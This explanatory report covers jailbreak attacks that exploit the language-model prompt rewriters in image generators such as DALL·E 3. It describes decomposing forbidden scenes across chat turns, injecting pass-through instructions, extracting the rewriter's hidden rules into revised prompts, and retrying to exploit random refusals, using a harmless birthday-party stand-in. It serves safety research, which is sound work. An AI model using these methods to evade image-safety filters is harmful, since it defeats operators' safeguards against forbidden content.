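# Jailbreak attacks that exploit the language-model rewriting stage of image generators

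## How a language model sits between the user and the image model

A text-to-image generator turns a written description into a picture. Companies such as OpenAI and Google run generators on their own machines and let the public use them through a chat assistant or a programming interface. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with that company's tools. The companies' rules typically forbid sexual images, gore and deceptive pictures of real people. A jailbreak is a request, or a series of requests, that gets a service to produce an image its rules forbid.

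In many of these services, a language model reads the user's request and writes a new description, usually a much longer one. The image model draws from this description instead of the user's own words. The language model is the prompt rewriter, and the text it produces is the revised prompt. The rewriter can improve the picture, and it can refuse a harmful request or tone it down. It may also change text that a filter has already approved, and researchers have found ways to exploit this.

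In October 2023, OpenAI added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT, with GPT-4 writing the image model's prompts. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists May 12, 2026 as the date of DALL·E 3's removal from the API. According to OpenAI's current developer documentation, the chat model still revises prompts automatically and returns the revised prompt with the image. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar tool for the Imagen models. It is on by default and shows the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words, so users who write longer prompts cannot see the text the image model received.

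### Why short requests need rewriting

The rewriter originally had more to do with training captions than with safety. Image models learn from pictures paired with captions. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues complained that captions from the web name the main subject but leave out nearly everything else, such as the background, the colours and the number of objects, and that some are advertisements. So they trained a captioning model to write long, detailed descriptions, ran it over their training pictures, and trained DALL·E 3 on a mix of 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones.

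Training almost entirely on long captions made DALL·E 3 better at following descriptions, but a model trained this way does poorly on a five-word prompt, which is unlike its training data. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4 expand short prompts into paragraphs. On Drawbench, a set of prompts that tests how well image models follow instructions, DALL·E 3 drew a correct picture 70.4% of the time from the short prompts and 81.0% of the time from GPT-4's expansions. The same expansions raised the older DALL·E 2 only from 49.0% to 52.4%, and Stable Diffusion XL from 46.9% to 51.1%. A vision-capable version of GPT-4 judged the images against the original short prompts, and Betker and colleagues admit that it did no better than chance on some tasks, including counting objects. Still, DALL·E 3 gained so much more than the other models that its need for a rewriter probably comes in good part from how OpenAI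 trained it.

Developers in 2026 report much the same. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for building image models, found that training on short captions gives a weaker model, while training on long ones gives a stronger model that does poorly on short prompts unless a rewriter expands them. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) gives this mismatch between long captions and short prompts as its reason for including a small rewriter. *Qwen-Image-PE* (2026) raised an overall quality score from 54.36 to 62.17 by adding a large, specially trained rewriter to an unchanged image model, and a far smaller version reached 60.28. A company that removed the rewriter for safety reasons would have to accept visibly worse pictures.

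### From request to picture

Companies seldom publish the exact layout of their safeguards, so *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) inferred OpenAI's by measuring how long DALL·E took to answer different prompts. The general order of the safeguards is still fairly clear.

An input filter first checks the user's request. The simplest filter is a list of banned words, which takes little compute to run but is easy to evade with a word that is not on the list. More elaborate filters turn the request into numbers and measure how close it is to known sensitive content, or use a language model to check it against the rules. If the request passes, the prompt rewriter uses it and the company's standing instructions to write the revised prompt. If the rewriter refuses, the service can detect the refusal and return an error. Villa and colleagues point out that language models' responses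 vary from run to run, so a rewriter can refuse a request once and accept the identical request a minute later.

A post-rewrite check may then examine the revised prompt or the combined conversation before image generation begins. The text next goes to the text encoder, the part of the image model that turns words into the numbers that guide generation. Betker and colleagues name T5, a language model much older than GPT-4, as the encoder for DALL·E 3. The encoder and the rewriter were trained separately, so they may interpret the same sentence differently. Most current image models then start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the encoder's numbers, until a picture remains.

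The output filter comes last and checks the finished picture. This gives it an advantage over the earlier checks, because the rules are about the picture, but it still misses some violations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which adversarial prompts produced 3,112 pictures, 685 of which an automated grader judged to break the rules. The check on the text would have caught 529 of those 685, the check on the picture 598, and the two together 658. The text check would therefore have caught 60 pictures that the picture check missed, and 27 would have got past both.

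### What OpenAI asked the DALL·E 3 rewriter to do

Because a language model already stood in front of the image model, OpenAI also used it for safety. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which OpenAI published at launch, describes five protections in addition to filtering the training images. ChatGPT could refuse to write a prompt, classifiers looked for rule-breaking messages between the user and ChatGPT, blocklists caught particular words, and image classifiers inspected the results. The fifth protection was the rewriting itself. While adding detail, ChatGPT was supposed to remove the names of public figures, describe branded objects generically, and specify attributes of people whom the user had left vague. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT replaced a famous basketball player's name with a reference to a professional basketball player.

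Microsoft, which sold access to DALL·E 3 through its Azure cloud service, likewise described its default prompt rewriting as steering the model away from sexual, hateful and violent content. Toning down harmful wording without refusing the request is called softening. The next section covers how much the DALL·E 3 rewriter softened prompts.

The instruction about people's attributes came from a trial with early users, in which pictures of people mostly showed young white women. OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to ask for more varied people, and it also tried sending the revised prompt through a second language model. It scored each version internally for compliance with its guidelines. The tuned instructions alone reached 64.0, adding a second pass by GPT-4 reached 75.3, and adding one by a specially trained GPT-3.5 reached 77.1. OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions alone, citing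 speed, performance and user experience, although it knew that the versions with a second pass followed its guidelines more closely. These scores concern representation and don't directly measure resistance to jailbreaks.

The rewriter also made mistakes when nobody was attacking it. Early versions added people to scenes where the user had asked for none, and gave human ethnic traits to nonhuman characters. In one fantasy scene about tiny potato kings, the rewriter added a middle-aged man and a young woman among the potato citizens. OpenAI conceded that automatic rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt". That is harmless in the potato scene, but it matters more when a filter has already approved the request based on its original meaning.

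### A service that forbids birthday parties

To explain the attacks without reprinting harmful material, this section uses an imaginary service that bans only pictures of birthday parties. Researchers use similar substitutes. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, a survey by Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), describes one group that treated pictures of dogs and cats as forbidden, and another that chose ten everyday categories, including boats and clocks.

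If a user types "draw a birthday party" and the input filter's word list includes "birthday", the filter blocks the request before the later stages run.

Without the filter, the same four words go straight to the rewriter. It might also refuse, or it might soften the request and describe some children eating sandwiches on a lawn. Or it might do what it was built to do and describe the party in detail, with nine children in paper hats crowded round a table, a girl leaning over a cake with six lit candles, and balloons tied to the chairs. The image model has no rule about parties, so it draws a picnic from the softened description and a birthday party from the detailed one.

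The paragraph about the candles does not contain the word "birthday", so if the service moved its word list from before the rewriter to after it, the list would miss a description of what the rule forbids. A check after the rewriter has to recognise a described scene, which is harder than spotting a word. An output filter that can recognise a birthday party in a picture would have a fair chance of catching the image, whatever words produced it.

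### What approval of a request leaves open

The weakness that the attacks share can be put in a few symbols. Let x be the user's request, R(x) the revised prompt, and M(R(x)) the picture that the image model draws from it. Let h measure how harmful a text is, and let the input filter be perfect, so that it approves x exactly when h(x) is below some limit ε. From the filter's approval it follows that

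h(x) < ε.

What the service needs is

h(R(x)) < ε,

and the first statement does not imply the second. To get from one to the other, the service needs a further premise, that R never turns an approved request into a harmful description. That is a claim about the rewriter, and a better reading of x cannot establish it. An engineer could try to build a filter that predicts R(x), but since the rewriter's output varies from run to run, the dependable course is to read the text it actually produced.

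A request to the birthday service for "a girl turning six, with all her friends round her" contains no forbidden word, so it passes the filter. The rewriter, which is designed to supply plausible detail, then adds the cake and the candles. The service's own language model has introduced the forbidden details, and the user may not have been trying to get them.

Liu and colleagues make the same separation when they define jailbreaking. In their formula, the attacker maximises the harmfulness of the output while keeping the apparent toxicity of the input below a threshold. The attacker exploits the gap between how toxic the input appears and how harmful the output is. A rewriter adds another transformation between input and output, so the attacker now maximises the harm of M(R(x)), the image generated from the rewritten prompt, while the constraint still applies to the original prompt x.

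Checking R(x) after the rewrite closes this gap if the check is reliable. A smaller gap remains because the text encoder's numerical representation of R(x) guides the image generation, and that representation may not match the checker's interpretation of the words.

R can also turn a harmful x into a harmless description. OpenAI's Images 2.0 card compares an ordinary mode with a "thinking" mode, in which a reasoning model works on the request before the image model draws. Before any blocking, adversarial prompts produced rule-breaking pictures 22.0% of the time in the ordinary mode and 6.7% in the thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to training the thinking model to turn such requests into safe ones.

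Conversation opens the gap wider. Chat services let a user refine a picture over several messages, which requires conversation memory, the mechanism that carries earlier messages into the prompt for the next picture. The revised prompt at message t is then R(x₁, …, xₜ), a function of everything said so far, while the input filter may have looked at the messages one at a time. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, write the process as

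I = F_out(M(Mem(F_in(Q)))),

where Q is the sequence of messages, F_in and F_out are the input and output filters, Mem is the memory, M is the image model and I is the picture. The order of the brackets matters. The system scans each message, stores those that pass, and only then combines them, with no further check on the combination before drawing starts. At the birthday service a first message could ask for a table with a cake, a second could seat some children round it, and a third could add candles and paper hats. Each message asks for something permitted, and the rule covers only the whole.

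Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that chat services had this kind of memory, while APIs processed each request in isolation. OpenAI's API now lets developers build on earlier responses and images.

### Attacks that need the service's rewriter

Attackers also use language models, and the literature tends to group together all attacks that involve one. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, divide earlier attacks into those that search for substitute words and those in which a language model rephrases the forbidden request. Liu and colleagues list several of the second kind. In these attacks, the attacker uses their own language model to write a prompt that a patient person could also have written. If such a prompt succeeds, it exposes a fault in the filter that let the wording through, or in the image model that produced a forbidden picture from innocent-looking words.

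Other attacks work because of how the service's own rewriter changes the text. The rewriter might follow an instruction that the user has slipped into the request, or assemble scattered details into the scene that the rule forbids. The rest of this report covers only attacks that depend on the rewriter in this way. If an attack would work just as well with a rewriter that copies its input, so that R(x) = x, it usually isn't one of them.

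Some attacks only partly exploit the rewriting stage. An attacker can use their own language model to break a forbidden scene into harmless-looking parts, then rely on the service's language model to put them back together. Such an attack belongs to the subject because of that second step. Few experiments compare the service's rewriter with one that copies the prompt unchanged, so in some cases one has to judge from the attack's mechanism how much the rewriter contributed.

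### Accepted prompts and forbidden pictures

Studies of these attacks report two rates that are easy to confuse. The bypass rate is the share of attack prompts that a service accepts, whatever the picture shows. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a picture judged to show the forbidden content. If the birthday service accepts 100 disguised requests but draws only picnics, the bypass rate is 100% and the attack success rate is 0%.

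OpenAI tested the finished DALL·E 3 system on 500 prompts from its early trial that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image side of the system, including its output filter, blocked a further 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure, and the rest produced pictures without one. Counting every prompt that got past ChatGPT as a bypass would give a rate of 66%, and counting every prompt that returned a picture would give about 37%, even though fewer than 1% of the prompts produced a public figure.

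One figure also can't be used to estimate the other. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* breaks down the results of a later adversarial test by category. The middle column below is a bypass rate, because it counts all the pictures the service would have shown, both safe and unsafe. OpenAI tested two models, Sunburst and Flare, and these figures are for Sunburst.

| Type of forbidden content | Service returned a picture | Picture broke the rules |
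|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.9% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.7% | 0.64% |
| Political | 90.8% | 0.35% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 89.8% | 2.86% |
| All categories | 78.1% | 1.09% |

Political prompts were about eight times as likely as sexual prompts to return a picture, but somewhat less likely to return a forbidden one. Political prompts and prompts about wrongdoing had nearly the same bypass rate, but their success rates differed by a factor of eight.

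The attack success rate equals the bypass rate multiplied by the share of accepted prompts that lead to a forbidden picture. That share was about 2% in the DALL·E 3 test, and it depends on what happens between acceptance and drawing, which is where the rewriter works. When the rewriter softens prompts, it lowers this share without lowering the bypass rate. Attackers can also lower the share by accident if they disguise a request so thoroughly that the image model no longer draws what they wanted, a failure that Zhao and colleagues call over-detoxification. An 80% bypass rate in one paper therefore cannot be ranked against a 30% success rate in another, even on the same service.

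Comparing two success rates also requires care. A person or program judges whether each picture shows the forbidden content, and a strict judge will count fewer successes than a lenient one. The number of tries matters too, because a rewriter that refuses a request once may accept it on the next attempt. OpenAI's figures come from fixed sets of prompts, and an attacker who reads each refusal, adjusts the wording and tries again could succeed more often than those prompts did.

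## What the DALL·E 3 rewriter did to harmful requests

OpenAI's launch documents describe how the DALL·E 3 rewriter was meant to handle harmful requests, but they give little idea of how far it toned them down. Villa and colleagues measured this in 2024 using DALL·E 3's API, which returned the revised prompt along with each picture. This let them compare their requests with what the image model received.

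### 42 prompts in 27 languages

The researchers took 42 harmful prompts from three earlier studies of image generators and put each one into 27 languages, including English. They sent every version to DALL·E 3 three times, once by itself and once with each of two prefixes asking the rewriter to leave the wording unchanged. The prefixes differed on whether the rewriter should translate the prompt into English. This made 42 × 27 × 3 = 3,402 requests.

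The languages varied in how often they appear in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. The most common was English, with 45.5% of the pages, and the least common was Hawaiian, with about 14,000 pages. DALL·E 3 returned a picture for 1,750 of the requests, a bypass rate of 51%. The rate varied considerably by language (covered in a later section). The English requests give the clearest evidence on softening because the rewriter didn't have to translate them.

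Two-thirds of the requests had a prefix instructing the rewriter to add nothing, which few ordinary users would include. Villa and colleagues pool the three forms of request, so their figures may understate how much the rewriter normally changed.

### Measuring the change in a prompt

Villa and colleagues scored the texts with OpenAI's Moderation API, a free classifier that developers can run on their users' messages. It gives a text a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, such as violence, hate and sexual content, and flags the text if a score is high enough. It covered 11 categories at the time, so each request has a list of 11 scores, a, and its revised prompt has another, b. The researchers treated these lists as arrows in an 11-dimensional space and compared them in two ways.

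The first measure, toxicity theme similarity, is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

(a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The numerator multiplies the matching scores and adds the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of the squared scores. Since no score is negative, the result lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the two texts have their scores in the same proportions, which would be true even if the rewriter had halved every score.

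The second, toxicity absolute change, compares the lengths:

(‖b‖ − ‖a‖) / ‖a‖ × 100%.

Despite its name, this is a relative change. In the notation of the first section, ‖a‖ stands in for h(x), the harmfulness of the request, and ‖b‖ for h(R(x)), the harmfulness of the revised prompt. A negative result means the rewriter softened the text.

Suppose the service that forbids birthday parties has a moderation tool with only three categories: cake, candles and presents. A request scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and its revised prompt scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0. The lengths of these two sets of scores are √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1 and √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, so toxicity changes by −50%. The theme similarity is the cosine, (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (1 × 0.5) = 0.96. The revised prompt is still about cake and candles, but its scores for both are lower. If the rewriter had replaced the cake and candles with presents,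 giving scores of 0, 0 and 0.5, toxicity would also have fallen by 50%, but theme similarity would have been 0.

### How far the rewriter softened the English prompts

DALL·E 3 accepted 33 of the English prompts, apparently out of 126, counting each prompt's three forms separately. Their toxicity fell by 64.46% on average and by 83.72% at the median. Villa and colleagues call this an implicit filter because it makes requests milder without refusing them, and they consider it a promising direction for safety research.

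Toxicity fell very unevenly across the prompts. The median reduction was 83.72%, so 17 of the 33 prompts lost at least that much of their toxicity. No prompt can lose more than 100%, so for the mean reduction to be 64.46%, the other 16 must have lost between 27% and 44% on average, and some of them may have become more toxic. An attacker would be more interested in those 16 prompts than in the median.

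The sample also excludes rejected requests. The service returned a revised prompt only when it returned a picture, so nobody outside OpenAI could see how the rewriter had changed the requests that were rejected. If a later check blocked the revised prompts that were still harsh, the remaining 33 would look well softened even if the rewriter had often done a poor job. The figures therefore better describe the text that reached the image model after all the text checks than the performance of the rewriter alone.

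Cutting a text's harm score by 84% removes very little harm if the score was already low. Across all 27 languages, DALL·E 3 accepted only 19 requests that the moderation tool had flagged in their original wording, so at least 14 of the 33 English prompts must have been below the tool's threshold before the rewriter changed them.

### Milder words for the same scene

According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, each score is the classifier's confidence that a text contains a certain kind of content, not a measure of how bad the content is. A fall of 84% therefore means much lower confidence that the text is harmful, which a rewriter can cause by changing the words while leaving the scene mostly the same.

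Villa and colleagues print only one example in full with its scores, a request for a picture of a starving, injured person. The rewriter kept the hunger and the visible injuries, described both more gently, and asked for an image that would inspire empathy. The toxicity score fell by 97.81%, and the theme similarity was 74.35%. An image model that followed the revised prompt would still have drawn a starving, injured person. The person might have looked more dignified, which may be worth having, but the picture is unlikely to have been 98% less disturbing.

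The rewriter also makes prompts longer, and that alone could lower the scores. A sentence about an injury may stand out less to a classifier when five more sentences describe the light and the furniture around it. In a related earlier attack on Stable Diffusion, an open image model, researchers padded forbidden requests with unrelated details and got about half of them past the model's filter for sexual content. To separate softening from padding, one would have to add harmless detail to the original prompts, without changing their wording, and score them again. Villa and colleagues don't report such a test.

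OpenAI also wanted the rewriter to remove the names of public figures and brands, but the toxicity score doesn't measure this because the moderation tool has no category for either. A revised prompt that dropped a politician's name might get the same score as the original request. The tool's existing categories also differ in reliability, and the length of the arrow doesn't account for this. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) rates a later version of the tool at 0.950 for sexual text but only 0.637 for threatening harassment, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

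The softening figures of 64% and 84% rely on text labels alone, which OpenAI had found to be a poor guide to what an image shows. When it built DALL·E 3's output filter for sexual images, OpenAI first labelled the training images by running a text classifier on their prompts, but found that prompts marked unsafe could still produce safe images. It then relabelled the training data with a tool that examined the images, and the filter's detection rate rose from 10.9% to 37.5% on a test set of 64 difficult sexual images, many with only a small offensive area. Villa and colleagues used an image classifier when they compared languages, but not for the 64% and 84% figures.

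### Flagged prompts that still became pictures

The study also contains evidence that harmful text got through. Villa and colleagues ran the moderation tool on all the requests and on the revised prompts that DALL·E 3 returned, then compared the results with what the service did.

| Text that the tool read | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that DALL·E 3 accepted | 19 | 1,731 |
| Requests that DALL·E 3 rejected | 344 | 1,308 |
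| Revised prompts behind the accepted requests | 11 | 1,739 |

OpenAI's public tool flagged 11 of the revised prompts as harmful, 0.6% of the accepted requests, and DALL·E 3 generated images from all 11. The table doesn't show how many of those images broke the rules, so these are bypasses but not necessarily successful attacks.

The true number of harmful revised prompts could well be higher. The tool flagged only 363 of the 3,402 requests, about 11%, although all of them came from a collection of harmful prompts. Language is probably part of the reason, since OpenAI reports that a later version of the tool is more accurate across forty languages. But a tool that misses so many harmful requests may also miss harmful revisions.

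Villa and colleagues conclude from the 19 and the 11 that the Moderation API wasn't among DALL·E 3's safeguards, either before or after the rewriter. But OpenAI lists "classifiers such as our existing Moderation API" among the protections in the system card. Both could be right, because the card describes ChatGPT, while the 3,402 requests went through the programming interface, which may have had different safeguards. OpenAI could also have run the same classifier with a more lenient threshold than the public version.

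In the table, the two systems often agreed. DALL·E 3 rejected 95% of the requests the public tool flagged, compared with 43% of the others. It therefore didn't automatically refuse everything the tool flagged, but it could still have used a related classifier at some stage.

### What DALL·E 2 rejected

Villa and colleagues sent 84 of their translated prompts to both DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 to find out whether OpenAI had simply reused the older system's filters. DALL·E 2 had no rewriter, and OpenAI still offered it at the time. Each system accepted about two-thirds of the prompts (58 for DALL·E 2 and 55 for DALL·E 3), but they disagreed on 19. DALL·E 2 accepted 11 of those, and DALL·E 3 accepted the other 8.

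Those 8 requests count against the theory that OpenAI reused the filters, because a shared filter should have stopped them in both systems. The theory could still be right if the old filter came after the new rewriter. It would then have checked softened text, and might have let through a request that it would have blocked in the user's own words.

To test whether the rewriter's softening explained the difference, the researchers took the 100 most toxic revised prompts from which DALL·E 3 had generated an image and sent them unchanged to DALL·E 2, which rejected 23. DALL·E 2 received the same text as DALL·E 3's image model, so softening can't explain those rejections. DALL·E 3 therefore had no filter after the rewriter that was at least as strict as DALL·E 2's filters.

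Of the 23 prompts that DALL·E 2 refused, the moderation tool had flagged at most 11, so it had passed at least 12. Some of those 12 or more may have been false alarms, since DALL·E 2 relied partly on a list of banned words, which also catches innocent uses. DALL·E 2 accepted the other 77, either because the rewriter had made even its most toxic output fairly mild or because the old filters were lenient. The experiment can't show which, because the researchers didn't also send DALL·E 2 the original requests behind those 100 revised prompts.

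### The same request, refused and then accepted

During their tests, Villa and colleagues noticed that DALL·E 3 sometimes rejected a prompt on one attempt and accepted it on another. They attribute this to randomness in the rewriter. They also take it as a sign that a safety check came after the rewriter, since the result of such a check would depend on how the prompt had been rewritten.

Microsoft's documentation for the Azure version supports the first part of this. Microsoft describes the rewriting as non-deterministic and says customers couldn't turn it off. But the image model also starts from random noise, so the same revised prompt can produce one picture that the output filter blocks and another that it passes. OpenAI explains that when the output filter detected a sexual image, the service ran the prompt again while steering the image model away from such content. A request could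 therefore have changed from refused to accepted without any change in the revised prompt. The study doesn't report how often verdicts flipped, or how many flips happened before image generation began.

Whatever the cause, repeating a request quickly raises the chance that it gets through. If each attempt independently had a one in five chance of passing, someone who sent the request ten times would get it through at least once 89% of the time. Resending the same text doesn't help against a filter that always gives the same answer to it.

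### The reconstructed order of checks

Villa and colleagues put their results together in a diagram of the system. It draws on the response times, on the comparisons with DALL·E 2 and the moderation tool, and on OpenAI's published descriptions. In their reconstruction, a request to DALL·E 3 goes through four stages:

1. The rewriter reads the user's request first, and either refuses it or writes a revised prompt.
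2. A post-rewrite check reads the revised prompt.
3. Another check may compare the text encoder's numbers for the revised prompt with those for known harmful content.
4. The image model draws the picture, and an output filter inspects it, perhaps with face recognition to catch public figures.

This list has no input filter, although the typical layout in the first section begins with one. If the reconstruction is right, DALL·E 3's programming interface already checked R(x), as the formula in that section requires. Yet the service generated images from 11 revised prompts that OpenAI's own tool flagged, and from 23 that the older system would have rejected. So a check placed after the rewriter works only if it is strict enough and can recognise a harmful scene in the rewriter's wording.

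Some parts of the diagram are better supported than others. Microsoft says its Azure service also revises prompts first and filters content afterwards, which is good evidence for the second stage even if Azure's filters weren't identical to OpenAI's. The output filter appears in OpenAI's system card, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the researchers had read the card and used it to fill in the details.

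The third stage has the weakest evidence. The paper infers it from how other image generators work, and none of its experiments isolates such a check in DALL·E 3. The paper also labels the text encoder as CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, but Betker and colleagues point to T5, so that label is probably wrong. The order of the stages doesn't depend on which encoder it was, but a later section on negated requests returns to this question.

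The diagram also runs in a straight line from request to picture, while OpenAI's system could loop back and redraw an image that came out sexual. From outside, a successful redraw would look like an accepted request that took longer than usual. This kind of reconstruction seems able to recover the rough order of the checks, but it can easily miss an extra step or misrepresent how a particular check works.

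### Disclosure and retirement

Villa and colleagues also found that the ChatGPT website was sending users' browsers information about image generation that it didn't display, including the revised prompt and the stage at which a request had failed. They reported this to OpenAI on October 19, 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged the report three days later. They also sent OpenAI their paper before it appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. The paper describes how they extracted the rewriter's instructions, which the next section covers.

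OpenAI has since withdrawn the system they studied. It notified developers on November 14, 2025, and removed both DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its programming interface in May 2026. Microsoft had already retired DALL·E 3 on Azure on March 4. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give a later retirement date, August 30, 2026, for the official DALL·E GPT, a ready-made assistant for drawing pictures in ChatGPT.

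Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the experiment. The moderation tool used for measurement has also changed. OpenAI shut down its older text-only moderation models in October 2025, and the current tool scores 13 categories instead of 11. Villa and colleagues published a small version of the softening test, with 20 requests in Hawaiian, Lao, Nepali and Sinhala, but running it requires a working DALL·E 3. They warned at the time that OpenAI was continuously updating both models, so the published percentages may not have held throughout DALL·E 3's life. Their full dataset is still public, with codes in place of the harmful prompts, so other researchers can check the calculations or look more closely at the 16 English prompts that the rewriter softened least.

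## When the rewriter obeys the user's text

Softening depends on the rewriter following the operator's instructions, such as OpenAI's instruction to leave out the names of public figures. Those instructions are ordinary text that the service puts in front of the user's description, and the language model processes both as one sequence. If the description contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow that as well.

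### Rules and descriptions in one stream

Prompt injection means putting instructions into text that a language model is only supposed to process. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, argued that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions". They compared a language model to a computer that runs programs written in plain English, and processing untrusted text to running untrusted code. Earlier researchers had used injected instructions to divert a model from its task and to make it reveal its operator's instructions. A user of an image generator can likewise try to stop the rewriter from changing their text, or to make it reveal its rules.

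In both cases the user is the attacker, so the injection is direct. Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect injection, in which an attacker plants a command in a web page or email for someone else's assistant to read. They demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, including with commands invisible to a person viewing the page.

The first section wrote the revised prompt as R(x), which leaves out the operator's standing instructions because they stay the same from one request to the next. If s stands for those instructions, the rewriter really computes

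R(s + x),

where the plus sign means that one text follows the other. The operator wants s to determine what the model does and x to determine only what the picture shows, but joining two texts doesn't enforce that division. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give the operator's part priority. This makes mistakes rarer without ruling them out.

A rewriter is also harder to protect than a program that summarises emails, because its users are entitled to give it instructions. Someone who asks the birthday-party service for a picnic may want it in watercolour, with a plain background and no people, and a rewriter that ignored these requests would be useless. It has to follow instructions about the picture while resisting most instructions about its own job. A request to leave the wording alone is about the rewriter's job, but many honest users have a reason to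 make it.

### Asking for the text unchanged

OpenAI invited such requests in *What's new with DALL·E-3?*, which told developers that they couldn't switch the rewriting off but could get closer to what they had asked for by including instructions to the rewriter in the prompt. According to a developer who copied the passage into a forum post, *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, OpenAI's documentation even supplied a sentence for this, worded as a test of the tool. OpenAI was therefore publishing a way around a component that it also relied on for safety.

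The people who made this demand wanted harmless pictures. In another forum thread, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, one user wanted a simple painting of a sunflower with bees, and the rewriter produced a paragraph about pollen, petals and wispy clouds. Another user asked for OpenAI's logo on a green background. The rewriter, which was instructed to describe brands generically, replaced the logo with an emblem of openness and artificial intelligence, and the user got a green coin with a dollar sign on it.

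An OpenAI employee who worked on DALL·E 3 replied with two wordings, one for short prompts and one for long ones. The sunflower user reported that the first worked and the second didn't, which the employee said was expected for such a short prompt. Someone else tried both without success, and a few people recommended their own phrasings. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that pass-through requests worked sometimes but not reliably.

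It is unclear whether pass-through requests also stopped the rewriter from softening prompts. The documented sentence was mainly about added detail. A rewriter could add nothing and still swap a violent word for a milder one, or it could apply the request to every kind of change. Villa and colleagues took their two prefixes from OpenAI's documentation, but they pool the three forms of request, so the effect of a pass-through request on softening has not been measured.

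There are some hints that the rewriter's obedience was limited. In the one example printed in full, which describes a starving, injured person, the revised prompt opens with a remark about the simplicity of the image. The prefixes contain similar remarks but the original description does not, so this was probably a pass-through request. If so, the rewriter included part of the prefix in its description, added several details anyway, and still softened the text heavily.

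The pooled figures also suggest that the rewriter heavily softened some pass-through requests. Of the 33 English prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, 17 lost at least 83.72% of their toxicity. If the service accepted the three forms equally often, 11 of the 33 had no prefix and 22 had one. Even if all 11 plain prompts were among the 17, the other 6 must have had a prefix. But the service may well have accepted some forms more often than others, and even if it didn't, the prefixes could still have weakened softening a good deal, since as few as 6 of the 22 prompts with a prefix may have been heavily softened.

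Somebody could probably settle this with the study's public dataset. Sorting the 33 English prompts by prefix would give a first answer. Doing the same with the 1,750 accepted requests in all languages would give a more reliable one, although translation would complicate the comparison.

### What a pass-through request could gain

If the request works perfectly, then R(s + x) = x, and the image model draws from the user's own words, as it would in a service with no rewriter. This limits the damage, because the user has removed one protection but hasn't made the rewriter add anything harmful. It also closes the gap described in the first section, because the revised prompt is identical to x and a reliable check on either one covers both.

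Getting the rewriter to leave a prompt unchanged also has drawbacks for the attacker. Harsh wording that the rewriter would have toned down reaches the post-rewrite check intact, and DALL·E 3 rejected nearly all the requests that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged. The image model also receives a short prompt, which DALL·E 3 handled less accurately than a long one. The attack probably helped most when a request sounded mild but contained something the rewriter would have removed, such as the name of a politician or a cartoon character. Even then, a blocklist applied after the rewriter could have caught the name.

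OpenAI's newer services seem to handle the demand differently. In OpenAI's current image guide, automatic revision appears only under the Responses API, where a chat model calls the image generator as a tool. Developers who need a single picture from a single prompt can use the separate Image API, for which the guide lists no automatic revision. This may be a supported way to skip the rewriter. According to the guide, OpenAI also filters all prompts and generated images, and an error message can show whether the block came at the input or the output stage. Developers can choose a less restrictive filter through a parameter, which a sentence in an end user's description can't change by itself.

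That seems better than DALL·E 3's arrangement, because developers can get plain wording without having to bypass a safety component, and the filters apply either way.

### Getting the rewriter to disclose its rules

On July 29, 2024, Villa and colleagues extracted what appeared to be the rewriter's standing instructions from both ChatGPT and the programming interface. ChatGPT was easier to attack in some respects because it accepted longer inputs and explained its refusals, whereas the programming interface returned generic error messages.

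In ChatGPT, the model could reveal its rules in its reply. The API returned only an image and the revised prompt, so the researchers got the rewriter to put its rules in the revised prompt. The service then passed them to the image model as if they described a scene. The rules themselves were harmless, so a check for harmful content would not be expected to block them. To stop the leak, the operator would have needed a different check, such as one that blocks revised prompts that closely match the rules.

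This is stronger evidence of obedience than the forum reports, because here the rewriter carried out the user's task instead of its own. In the forum cases, OpenAI had encouraged users to ask for less rewriting, so a rewriter that complied was arguably doing what its operator wanted.

It is unclear how much of the extracted text was genuine. Villa and colleagues warn that a language model asked for its instructions may invent some or leave some out. They suggest sending requests that break a supposed rule to see whether the service behaves accordingly, or repeating the extraction and comparing the results. They used repetition on the programming interface, where the answers were inconsistent. Repetition exposes random inventions, but it would miss a plausible mistake or an omission that the model repeated every time.

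The extracted text does agree with what OpenAI had already published. Both versions prohibited pictures of public figures, and the API version also included an instruction to vary the people shown, much as OpenAI had described in the DALL·E 3 system card. The ChatGPT version didn't mention variety. Villa and colleagues take this as a sign of small differences between the two products, which is plausible, but an incomplete extraction would also explain the omission.

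An attacker who knows the rules can write prompts that target them. Villa and colleagues cite two of the extracted rules when they introduce their attack with negated requests, which the next section covers. But learning a rule does not itself produce a forbidden picture, and they report neither a bypass rate nor an attack success rate for the extraction. The post-rewrite check and the output filter were still in place, and neither depends on keeping the rewriter's instructions secret. OpenAI had also described much of the policy in public. Knowing the exact wording must save an attacker some trial and error, but how much is unknown.

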